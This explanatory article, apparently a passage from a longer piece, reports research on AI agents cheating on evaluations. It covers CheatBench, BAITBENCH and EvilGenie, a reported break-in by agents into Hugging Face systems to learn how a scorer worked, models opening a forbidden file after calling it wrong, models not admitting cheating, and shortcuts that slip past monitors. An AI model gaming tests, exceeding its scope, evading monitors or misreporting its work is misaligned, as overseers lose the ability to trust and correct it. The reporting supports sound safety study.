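Suppose honest attempts pass 20% of the time, a shortcut always passes, and a monitor catches 65% of shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues' two monitors caught between 42% and 65% of cheating on the SWE-bench tasks. If a caught attempt earns zero, the average reward for a shortcut is 0.35, compared with 0.20 for honest work. If a caught attempt loses a point, the average falls to −0.30 and training favours honest work. But a type of shortcut that the monitor catches only 30% of the time would still earn 0.40. The penalty therefore removes only the shortcuts that the monitor usually catches.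 Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's authors, told IT Brew that training may inadvertently teach models to evade monitors in this way. For this reason, METR praises OpenAI for not training against Sol's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes down as it works.

Unlike Thompson's circuits or the organisms in Avida, a language model can state that a shortcut is unwanted. Infobae describes a CheatBench case in which a Claude Opus model, after failing seven times to design a protein, found a file of another agent's designs. The model wrote that looking at or copying them would be wrong, then opened the file. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the AI Security Institute similarly found that reasoning about whether an action was cheating did not stop models from taking it.

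In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. A METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that agents joined in despite recognising that the break-in was outside their task, apparently mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

These cases show that the models knew the shortcut was unwanted. They do not fully establish why the models took it, since written reasoning may leave out whatever determined the action. The AI Security Institute found that models often cheated without writing anything about it, and it does not think they were trying to deceive anyone. When its researchers asked models afterwards whether they had cheated, the models identified their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

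Developers can tell an AI model not to cheat, a remedy that is useless against blind evolution because evolution cannot read rules. Kouremetis compared three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, and under it the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more with such instructions than without. Some of the remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure, so closing one exploit again left others.

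Instructions seem to work less well when a shortcut resembles ordinary work. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in the data for machine-learning tasks. Agents had to build a model that makes predictions from a table, and the public part of the table contained a pattern that was missing from the held-out part. Using the pattern broke no stated rule. Agents used it in 57.1% of runs, and telling them not to use it barely helped.

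An agent that relied on this shortcut scores much better on the public data than on the held-out data, and *BAITBENCH* uses that gap to judge whether a reported gain is real. In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark in which coding agents can easily edit the tests or write in the expected answers, held-out tests added little because a language model judge was already very good at detecting clear cases of cheating. A program can also fail a held-out test because of an honest mistake, so on ordinary code a failure does not show that the agent cheated.

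### A cure or better behaviour on known tests

Developers have reduced some kinds of cheating. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, exceeded its scope in 48.2% of cases, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none. OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes throughout training, from the choice of data to the grading during reinforcement learning.

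The improvement was smaller in other tests. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra's rate in CheatBench that month was, by coincidence, also 48.2%. The three tests count different things, so the figures could all be right. Astra may have learned to stay within its authorised scope, which would be an improvement in a common and dangerous situation, without learning to avoid shortcuts that nobody had forbidden.

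Developers also select models by testing them for bad behaviour, changing the training and releasing a version that does better. If they keep using the same tests, they can select a model that behaves well only in situations like those tests. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and OpenAI lists it among the limits on what Astra's results show. In Avida, fixed test inputs were enough to produce organisms that behaved differently under test. A language model has many more cues, including the wording of the task and an answer file placed where it is easy to find.

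METR argues that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour in future models could make it more worried, because the models might have learned to evade detection. A successful repair would also reduce visible misbehaviour, so a low rate cannot show whether the models were fixed or learned to hide it. METR thinks that outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to find out, and that a conventional test before release would not be enough.

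Gray Swan's figures are better evidence than a developer's own tests, since an outside organisation wrote the scenarios. But with only 25 scenarios, a model that behaved the same way in every repeat could pass them all and still, at 95% confidence, cheat in up to 11% of similar scenarios. The December results may be the tracker's most informative, because Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, so developers can now see where their models failed and train later versions on similar tasks.
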